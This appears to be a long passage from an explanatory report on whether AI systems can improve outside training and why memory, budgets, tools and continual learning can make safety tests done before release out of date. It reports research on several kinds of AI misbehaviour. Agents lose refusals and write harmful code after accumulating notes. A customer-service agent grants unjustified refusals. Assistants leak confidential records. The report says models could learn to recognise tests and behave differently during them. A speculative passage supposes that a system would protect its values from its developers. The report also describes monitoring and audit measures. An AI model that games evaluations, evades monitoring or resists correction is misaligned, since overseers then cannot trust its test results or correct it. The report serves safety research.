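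Recent figures for Anthropic suggest that outside money matters a great deal. The newsletter article *Anthropic vor dem Gröbaz, alle warnen vor der Blase* (Mandl, 2026) gives quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, a half-year loss of $80.7 billion and future computing costs of up to $750 billion. These numbers are secondhand, and a reported loss can include accounting charges that involve no spending. But if they are roughly right, revenue pays for only part of the expansion, and investors and lenders are betting that later models will earn much more.

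An agent with a small business has far less access to money of this kind. Luna applied for a loan, according to bzh.life, but the shop's $100,000 came from Andon Labs. If the shop kept losing money at the average rate of its first five months, the remaining $60,000 would last another seven and a half months, but the lease runs for three years.

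## Could improvement outside training outpace training?

Notes, longer reasoning and money have each improved AI systems by limited amounts so far. Soares expected much larger improvements, mainly on the evidence of human history. He thought a system could reach a point where many of its new abilities came from its own learning and reasoning, much faster than gradient descent had produced the old ones.

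### Genes and culture

Evolution built the human brain by selecting among small genetic changes over millions of years. But people can learn things during their lives and teach them to others, so knowledge builds up without genetic change. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, points out that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets with a single brain design, though none of these has any obvious connection with life on the African savannah.

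Culture can change much faster than genes. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 1% more surviving children than non-carriers. The odds of carrying it then rise by 1% per generation, so it needs roughly 460 generations, or 11,500 years, to spread from 1% of the population to half. A useful technique can spread that far in one lifetime, because people can learn it from anyone, not only from their parents.

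In the analogy, gradient descent corresponds to evolution and the weights to genes. What a trained system picks up from reading, notes and reasoning corresponds to learning and culture. In a passage that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Soares guessed that some system would eventually generalise well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without "many generations of killing off the least-successful rocket engineers". Soares calls this leap the "sharp left turn" in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He separately expected the good behaviour instilled by training to break down at that point.

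### How a machine might do it

In 2022, Victoria Krakovna and other alignment researchers suggested some ways a machine could make such a leap. A system might write documents to itself, or search for prompts that improve its own performance. Training might happen to produce a general method of learning, which would replace separate rules of thumb for each subject and let the system learn new subjects much faster. Or the system might become able to follow far longer chains of thought, because it gained a memory or read an explanation of how to reason step by step. It might then do a week's worth of thinking with the computation it used to need for a day's worth.

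Restricting a system's memory might not prevent this, because its outputs change the world and can return to it later as inputs. For example, an agent without a notepad could leave a comment in a program it will edit again.

The researchers also explained why the gains could be sudden. A single weak skill can hold back many strong ones. Suppose a research task needs five skills, and a system is 95% reliable at four of them but only 5% reliable at the fifth. It completes the task about 4% of the time. If the fifth skill also reaches 95%, the success rate rises to 77%.

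In a 2022 reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano named four ways a system might gain ability outside gradient descent. It might search internally for hypotheses that fit its data or for plans that work. Patterns of thought might compete for influence over its behaviour, as in natural selection, and some might come to dominate without the system having predicted they would be useful. It might reason about how to think better, or design and run new algorithms. Christiano accepted that some of these could cause real problems, but he didn't think they fundamentally changed the task of making AI safe. He also found Soares's account too vague to work with.

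Several of these mechanisms now exist in weaker forms. Agents keep notes, GEPA searches over prompts, and in-context learning is a fairly general learning method that nobody programmed in. But training has still contributed, by teaching models to use long reasoning well and, in the case of the website guides, to write better notes.

### Does training already absorb culture?

Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, argued in 2023 that evolution gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI. An animal's genes don't record what it learned during its life, so without culture almost all of that knowledge dies with the animal. Human ancestors gained enormously once they could pass their knowledge on. AI developers have much less to gain, because pretraining already puts a large part of human writing into the weights, and each new model builds on the data, code and methods of the last. Byrnes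 summarizes Pope as grouping language models with humans, who pass on huge numbers of ideas, rather than with other animals, which pass on very few.

Gradient descent is also much harder to outpace than evolution was. A whole life gives natural selection little information beyond how many offspring survived, whereas gradient descent computes a correction to every weight from each batch of text. Developers release new models every few months, while a human generation takes about 25 years.

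Pope's argument is weaker for what models learn after release, because most of that is lost when the context ends, much as an animal's knowledge is lost when it dies. A popular model is used in a vast number of sessions, so it may gain a lot of experience that nobody has yet found a good way to keep.

Another objection, from a reader of Pope's essay, is that having access to culture is different from being able to use it. The reader imagined making copies of their own mind at the age of 12 and giving them 1,000 years to read the whole internet. The copies probably wouldn't produce much of value, but copies made at 19 might produce something extremely useful. If AI systems have a similar threshold, a system that crossed it could suddenly get far more out of text it had already read. This is possible, but the argument rests on a thought experiment about a person, and nobody knows where such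 a threshold would be for a language model.

Pope did accept that progress could be fast if AI systems deliberately sought out new training data. His example was a system that improved its own bioengineering skills through a rapid cycle of biological experiments and analysis.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes thinks Pope's argument leaves out most of what makes knowledge grow. If mathematicians spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics, although they have received no new data. According to Byrnes, people make this kind of progress by generating ideas, selecting the ones that work, and continuing to build on those without any fixed end point. Evolution does the same with genetic variations. Pope wrote at length about how people generate and pass on ideas, but much less about how they select and build on them.

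The rules of a game or a proof checker such as Lean can separate good ideas from bad ones, but mathematicians built their subject long before proof checkers existed. Byrnes credits their progress to discernment, his term for a sense of whether ideas are plausible and fit together. Discernment works in any subject and improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. It matters most in subjects without a reliable verifier, such as law, military strategy and business.

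Byrnes grants some truth to the cynical view that people make little progress in these subjects in particular, except through real-world feedback such as a badly run company going bankrupt. But he argues that even in experimental science, scientists need discernment to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, and that some make far more lasting progress per measurement than others. He therefore rejects the idea that one could tell how far an AI system had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs.

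When he wrote this review, Byrnes thought that publicly available models did not significantly combine the three ingredients. A model could detect that an idea made no sense, but the correction lasted only as long as its context unless developers built it into later training. People, by contrast, can drop a false belief for good and leave old mistakes out of new textbooks.

### The three ingredients in 2026

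Current models clearly have the first ingredient, generation. Byrnes noted that AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. GPT-6 Astra has since disproved the 1931 Erdős conjecture described earlier, which is close to what he had in mind.

Selection works well when a program can check the answers but is less reliable otherwise, as the experiments with voting and reward models showed. Newer models may have better judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of how well its models and human researchers make decisions in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. These decisions call for something like what Byrnes calls discernment. However, Anthropic was testing its own model in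 a field where it has a lot of data and experience.

Accumulation is the weakest of the three. Memory systems such as Spark now provide some of what Byrnes found missing, but even the best results on *Continual Learning Bench* were modest. None of the experiments described so far shows a frozen model improving for months on varied work. AI companies accumulate knowledge much more successfully, but largely by training new models.

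The analogy therefore holds only in part. Gradient descent, like evolution, produced a general ability to learn, and what a system learns in use can accumulate to some extent. But human abilities have grown enormously over history while genes hardly changed, and nothing comparable has happened with frozen models. Better context management greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3, but people designed it, and the models did not improve it further themselves.

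### Would autonomous learning bring a sudden leap?

In an earlier discussion of Pope's essay, Byrnes suggested that progress could become very fast if somebody got autonomous learning to work stably in language models. AlphaZero, one of the first systems of its type, reached superhuman strength within days.

Another participant replied that any sudden, large improvement in algorithms would cause a leap, and asked why autonomous learning in particular should arrive suddenly. For that to happen, ordinary training data would have to run out, and researchers would have to go for years without finding a good substitute. They would then have to find a method that worked extremely well without first finding one that worked moderately well. It seems more likely that poor versions will come first, and that companies will use them as soon as they are worth the cost. The development of reasoning models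 fits this reply fairly well, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers has improved over several generations of models.

Byrnes answered by comparing two ways someone could spend a week trying to come up with a good AI experiment. They could read AI papers in random order, at exactly one second per word, or they could follow promising leads, stop to think and reread whatever confused them. The second way would obviously work far better, and Byrnes thinks current training is too much like the first. His opponent agreed that people learn much more efficiently than today's models, but expected autonomous learning to close the gap gradually, like other improvements.

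Even a system that learns very efficiently may have to wait for results. In an example from the same discussion, an AI system takes an hour to choose an experiment that has a 75% chance of success, while a person takes a week to choose one with a 50% chance. Either experiment then takes three weeks to run. The system can expect 0.75 successes about every 21 days and the person 0.5 every 28 days, so the system is only about twice as productive. It could run many experiments at once, but then it would need more computers.

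In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he doesn't expect language models to make the leap. He thinks they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year without human help. Instead, he expects someone to discover a much more efficient learning algorithm, more like the brain's. He guesses that it could reach human level with training on a single gaming graphics card, and that getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence would take no more than 30 person-years of research. The change would be sudden even if the system played no part in improving itself.

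The brain proves that a more efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not that researchers are close to finding one or that it would run on so little hardware. Byrnes does not defend the hardware estimate in the essay. But if he is right, we can infer little about how fast a later kind of AI would improve from the limits of notes and reasoning in today's models.

### When improvement compounds

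Whether small gains can build into something much larger depends on how much each gain helps to produce the next. A simple equation describes this:

d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^*a*

Here *C* is a system's capability, d*C*/d*t* is how fast it grows, and *k* is a constant. The exponent *a* sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement. If *a* is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed of improvement, so growth is exponential. If *a* is below 1, doubling the capability less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If *a* is above 1, growth is faster than exponential.

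This table compares how long each doubling of capability takes, assuming that *C* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.2 per year.

| Doubling | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1 years | 3.5 years | 2.9 years |
| Second | 5.9 years | 3.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Third | 8.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Fourth | 11.7 years | 3.5 years | 1.0 years |

The three cases look similar at first, so a short record of progress may not be enough to tell which one applies. With *a* = 1.5, the doublings come so quickly that capability would become infinite after ten years. In practice something would run out first, so *a* would fall.

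World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the outcome as a contest between self-improvement and diminishing returns, which arise because the easiest discoveries usually come first. So far, diminishing returns have easily outweighed self-improvement from notes kept by a frozen model, as in the Twenty Questions study.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The strongest feedback loop at present runs through training. AI systems help researchers find better training methods, which produce better AI systems. People often call this recursive self-improvement, but some use the term for any feedback and others only for growth faster than exponential, as two of the paper's authors point out in a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask more narrowly whether progress would keep speeding up if the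 number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

Their model centres on algorithmic efficiency. If it doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Progress in algorithmic efficiency sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability > 1

This is the same as asking whether *a* is above 1 in the equation for algorithmic efficiency. The researchers take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, each extra point on the index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each point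 makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

The evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

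They conclude that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. An average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had each added 4% and the last eight 14%, the total would still be just under fourfold, but the newest models would almost have reached the threshold.

Other evidence suggests that the loop is strengthening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from using chatbots for short snippets of code to using agents that edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their research.

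The conclusion also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research resources still tripled each year, the return to research would be ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1, and the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, so the present 9% would be enough. But if companies have been increasing their research resources more than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. METR's note calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a substantial acceleration cannot be ruled out.

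A loop that did start to accelerate might soon run into a bottleneck. Suppose training requires two processes that each use one unit of resources, and AI cuts what one process needs by a factor of 100. The total falls only from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency roughly doubles and then stops improving until someone makes the other process more efficient. Experiments could be such a bottleneck. According to an estimate cited in the paper, about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so they wouldn't make much difference if compute stopped growing.

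Acceleration could also be confined to work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, and affect the rest of the economy much less. But revenue adds to acceleration, because sales fund more compute, and this feedback loop operates alongside the one through research.

A measured gain of more than 15% in research productivity per point would be stronger evidence of acceleration, especially if AI were also speeding up the slowest parts of the work. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of how much researchers gain from a more capable model. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

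Full automation of AI research would not guarantee that progress accelerates, because ideas could become harder to find faster than AI systems got better at finding them. This may partly explain why forecasts seem to disagree. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In a survey published in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave an 8% chance.

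## Do tests and safety training done before release still hold?

Even slow improvement after release can cause safety problems. Developers and government institutes test models before release, and the results are useful only if the released system keeps behaving like the one they tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. Because the weights stay fixed after the freeze, the test results should stay accurate until the developer replaces the model.

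But only the weights are frozen. An agent's context, computing budget and tools can all change after the tests, which can change how it behaves.

### How a frozen model can outgrow its tests

Memory changes what the model reads before it acts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety tests cover a single task, whereas an agent in use may carry notes from months of unrelated work.

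Larger budgets can raise performance above the tested level because they allow more attempts, which makes at least one success more likely. Repeated attempts also make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request that it usually refuses. A model that refuses 99% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 100 independent tries, but an evaluator who asked only once would probably see a refusal. Evaluators can use large budgets too, but users can afford more attempts as prices fall. If prices fall fivefold in a year, attempts that cost an evaluator $5,000 today would cost a user $1,000 next year.

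New resources let an AI system do more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity because "with the right tools and access" it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them. A test without those tools could miss the danger, and a customer may later connect tools that no tester tried.

Extra computation can also make a system less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) let a program search for a better way to organise a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The program replaced the agent's single answer with three answers and a step that chose among them. On a set of requests for harmful code, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The choosing step tended to prefer detailed answers, which were often more harmful. If the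 three answers were independent and the step always picked a harmful one when there was one, the rate would have been 1 − 0.456³ = 91%. This is higher than the observed 83.1%, so such a preference could explain the whole rise.

### When the weights change during use

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative focuses mainly on models that keep training after release. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and has little knowledge of how to exploit security flaws.

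Six months later, both results could be out of date. CodeBot may have learned about exploits from security researchers doing legitimate work. Many users will have argued with its refusals, usually for good reasons, so training it to satisfy users will have made it refuse less. It may also have learned to recognise test-like questions and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. All of this can happen without an attacker. Continuous testing might not solve the problem, because CodeBot could learn from the tests how to pass them.

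The essay distinguishes memory from this kind of learning. A developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Memory is therefore easier to repair, but notes can still make a test result out of date. The essay's concerns apply to the two kinds of system as follows.

| Concern | Frozen model with memory | Model whose weights change |
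|---|---|---|
| New dangerous knowledge | Possible, through notes and documents | Possible |
| Fewer refusals | Possible, but clearing the memory reverses it | Possible, and hard to reverse |
| Different behaviour during tests | Possible, if notes help it recognise tests | Possible |
| Forgetting its safety training | No, though context can outweigh the training | Possible, through catastrophic forgetting |
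| Return to the tested version | Clear the memory | Restore a saved copy of the weights |

The essay suggests several remedies. Regulators could limit how far a model may drift from its tested state before it needs new tests, or require logs of what it learned. Developers could separate the parts of a model that learn from the parts that keep it safe. Researchers could monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes. According to the essay, none of these is fully developed. When it was published in January 2026, it described continual learning in the weights of leading models as some way off, so the middle column matters more for now.

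### Why outside learning might escape alignment training

In the notation from the first section, safety training adjusts the weights θ so that π_θ(· | *c*) gives good outputs for the contexts *c* that occur in training. When the model behaves badly, gradient descent makes that behaviour less likely. After release, an agent may build up a new context *c*′ from its own notes. If the notes make it more capable, no training step has corrected how it behaves with them. Soares also worries that a system might become much more capable in this way before its developers could respond.

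This argument shows that the correction is missing, but not that behaviour will get worse. For that to happen, something has to push behaviour in that direction. A person, for example, can learn chemistry from a textbook without becoming less honest.

Memory can provide such a push if the agent keeps whatever seems to have worked. Suppose a customer-service agent saves the actions that earned high ratings. Customers like refunds, so its notes will favour refunds even when the company doesn't owe them. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it rewards the wrong thing, but developers can at least inspect the reward and test the result before release.

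### Experiments on accumulated memory

Shao and colleagues tested whether safety training still holds when a model's weights stay fixed but its context changes. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of software bugs three times and summarised useful strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

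The strategies came from ordinary programming work, so the agent became less safe without any harmful notes. However, the comparison was with an empty memory, and any long text about completing coding tasks might have had some of the same effect. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%, which reversed a little over a quarter of the drop.

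In another experiment, researchers gave seven models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They wrote 40 cases in which the action that had usually earned good feedback was wrong for the new request. In one, a medical agent whose records favoured reassurance told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful action in more than 60% of cases. Without the records, none of the models did so. Since the researchers designed the records to mislead, these figures don't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

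They also simulated 100 customer-service conversations in which the agent built its own memory. Its behaviour on test questions stayed stable for about 50 conversations, then became much worse by the 60th. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. When another model trained itself on its own data, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Occasional tests could catch a gradual decline, but an agent with 100 customers a day could undergo the sudden change within its first day.

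Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied memory that nobody had designed to mislead. Their office assistants handled thousands of routine messages for a medical practice and a university registrar. After every 200 messages, the researchers copied the memory and tested the assistant on the same 40 requests. They did not save these requests to memory, and they also ran each one without memory. They counted a violation only if the answer was unsafe with memory, safe without it, and traceable to something the assistant had stored.

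This design matters because the work itself can become riskier over time. When an assistant handled real Enron emails from the months before the company collapsed, violations increased even without memory because the emails had become more sensitive. With the requests held constant, violations still generally rose as memory grew. Violation rates reached 30% to 50% for systems that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that kept only recent messages. The trend remained when the messages were shuffled, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

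The 40 requests came from a pool that had caused problems in a pilot, so the percentages are much higher than ordinary users would see. Randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. Most of the failures were lapses of confidentiality or accuracy, such as using one patient's records to answer another patient, and don't suggest that the assistant had acquired new aims. They are still difficult to prevent without making memory less useful, because much of its usefulness comes from searching widely through old notes.

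The researchers found a similar trend in agents that work directly on a user's computer. They gave agents 20 programming tasks that could expose passwords or other credentials, and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes. Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and software they tested. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% with one piece of software and 30% with another, and no agent pointed out the danger.

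Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) also found in *MemEvoBench* that biased memory updates made agents substantially less safe, and that fixed safety instructions in the prompt were not enough to prevent this.

### Changes in stated views

Text other than notes about past work can also change a model's behaviour. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, had them debate or read, then asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which an action, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a view. The table shows how often the answers and actions changed.

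| Activity | GPT-5: answers | GPT-5: actions | Claude Sonnet 4: answers | Claude Sonnet 4: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with another model | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Reading long texts | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Researching a topic online | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and another would refuse. A good argument might reasonably change a model's answer in these cases, so the debate figures are weak evidence of how firmly a model would refuse something clearly dangerous. The reading results are more relevant to everyday use because nobody was arguing with the model. Grok 4 changed the most, giving different answers to 27.2% of political questions after reading texts from the opposing side.

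A change of view can also be an improvement, but it makes safety testing harder because a model's answers at the start of a session may not describe its behaviour later on.

### Newly trained facts

A developer might avoid the problems of memory by training new facts into the model's weights, but this can change its behaviour too. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model on harmful material in one area, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in many others. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) showed in *Knowingly Wrong* that fine-tuning on harmless falsehoods can have the same effect.

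Researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, varying how wrong the answers were. A mildly wrong trivia answer might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then asked the model unrelated questions designed to reveal bad behaviour. The share of its answers that were misaligned, meaning they showed harmful or hostile attitudes, was 4% after training on mildly wrong mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics.

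Companies are unlikely to train on such nonsense, so the researchers also changed single facts from recent news. For each of 12 facts, they generated one set of training data with a model instructed to assert the false version and another with a model told a coherent story in which the false version was true. Both sets taught the model trained on them to state the same falsehood, but the set based on the story produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

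The researchers attribute this to how far the model comes to believe what it says. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model still represented the original fact as true. The more it represented that fact as true while stating the false one, the more misaligned it became. The researchers' explanation fits the results well but isn't proven, because the two kinds of training data also differed in wording.

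Checking the data for harmful content would not have helped, because a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset. The filters the researchers tried did catch 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. A true update could cause the same problem if it contradicts what the model learned in earlier training. The researchers did not test updates about events not covered by that training, and they used only one form of fine-tuning, on Qwen and Gemma models. Even so, the results are a good reason to repeat safety tests after a small factual update.

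### How far the replies succeed

Safety training still has some effect when a model learns in context, which partly answers the alignment argument. The model interprets its notes with the same network that safety training shaped, so it can apply what it learned there to new knowledge. Qwen3-Coder refused nearly all of the harmful requests before its coding strategies were added to its context, and more than half afterward. Developers could include long memories in safety training, which would probably help most when an agent's later notes resemble the training examples.

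People can also read and edit stored text. This works well for repairs, because clearing the memory restores the model that passed the tests, though it also erases everything useful the system had learned. Detecting the problem is harder. In one example from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, a system merged two employees' severance payments into a note that gave a range of £15,000 to £25,000. The assistant then promised another employee £20,000. Each original message was harmless, and the note would probably have looked harmless too.

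Software can help by checking which notes the system has retrieved before the model answers. One such monitor caught 97% of violations at the medical practice and 98% at the registrar, but its overall scores suggest that roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that aims left in memory can carry over to a later, aligned agent, and that auditing the notes reduces this but does not eliminate it.

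Another reply is that developers can keep applying gradient updates during deployment. They could then correct a system as it learns, whereas evolution could change genes only between generations. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training objectives for this that combine a term for current preferences with a penalty for departing from behaviour developers have approved. A strong penalty can make new corrections harder to learn, as SDFT's trouble with changed facts suggests.

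Continued training restores the missing correction, but the model is then no longer the one evaluators tested. Developers also have to notice bad behaviour before they can train against it, and the training may not fully work. When Shao and colleagues gave a self-trained model extra safety training, its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training. An update can also cause new problems, as the results on false facts show. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* argues that many current alignment methods assume a single static model and are unsuited to one that keeps changing.

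A more speculative reply is that a system's values may be settled before learning outside training becomes its main source of ability. Suppose a system comes to understand how its actions affect its own future values while it still gets most of its ability from gradient descent. If its values are good at that point, it has a reason to protect them from later changes, much as an honest person might avoid a job that would put them under pressure to lie. A system with bad values would have the same reason to protect them, including from its developers, so the reply depends on training having succeeded by then. Current models give it little support, since a debate or a long text can change many of their answers, though contested opinions may be easier to change than basic aims.

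### What developers' rules require

AI companies have begun to allow for some of these changes. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, several times since 2023. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that some of its earlier tests had not used basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models' abilities was low, and began tracking such gaps. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

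Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports covering all its deployed models, and in May it refined how it updates its risk assessments of individual models between regular reports. Its published record of changes to the policy includes no rule for testing agents with accumulated memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method would suit such tests, because a tester can copy an agent's memory at intervals and ask the same questions each time.

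Small gains after release matter more when a model is already close to a danger threshold. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. But it also said, as it had in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities and risks.)

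OpenAI now relies more on monitoring models in use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It also monitors its leading models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. In August, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, after deciding that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitored.

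Monitoring partly avoids the snapshot problem because it observes the system with the memory, tools and budget it actually has. But it can detect a dangerous action only when the system plans or attempts it, whereas a test before release can reveal the danger before anyone is exposed to it.

The rules are also changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. In September the company published principles for outside audits. According to the Russian news report *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей* (2026), these audits would not be tied to particular releases. Auditors would check whether evidence supports the company's safety claims during training, testing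 and use, and whether the conditions those claims depend on still hold. OpenAI said it was discussing pilot projects with several outside organisations.
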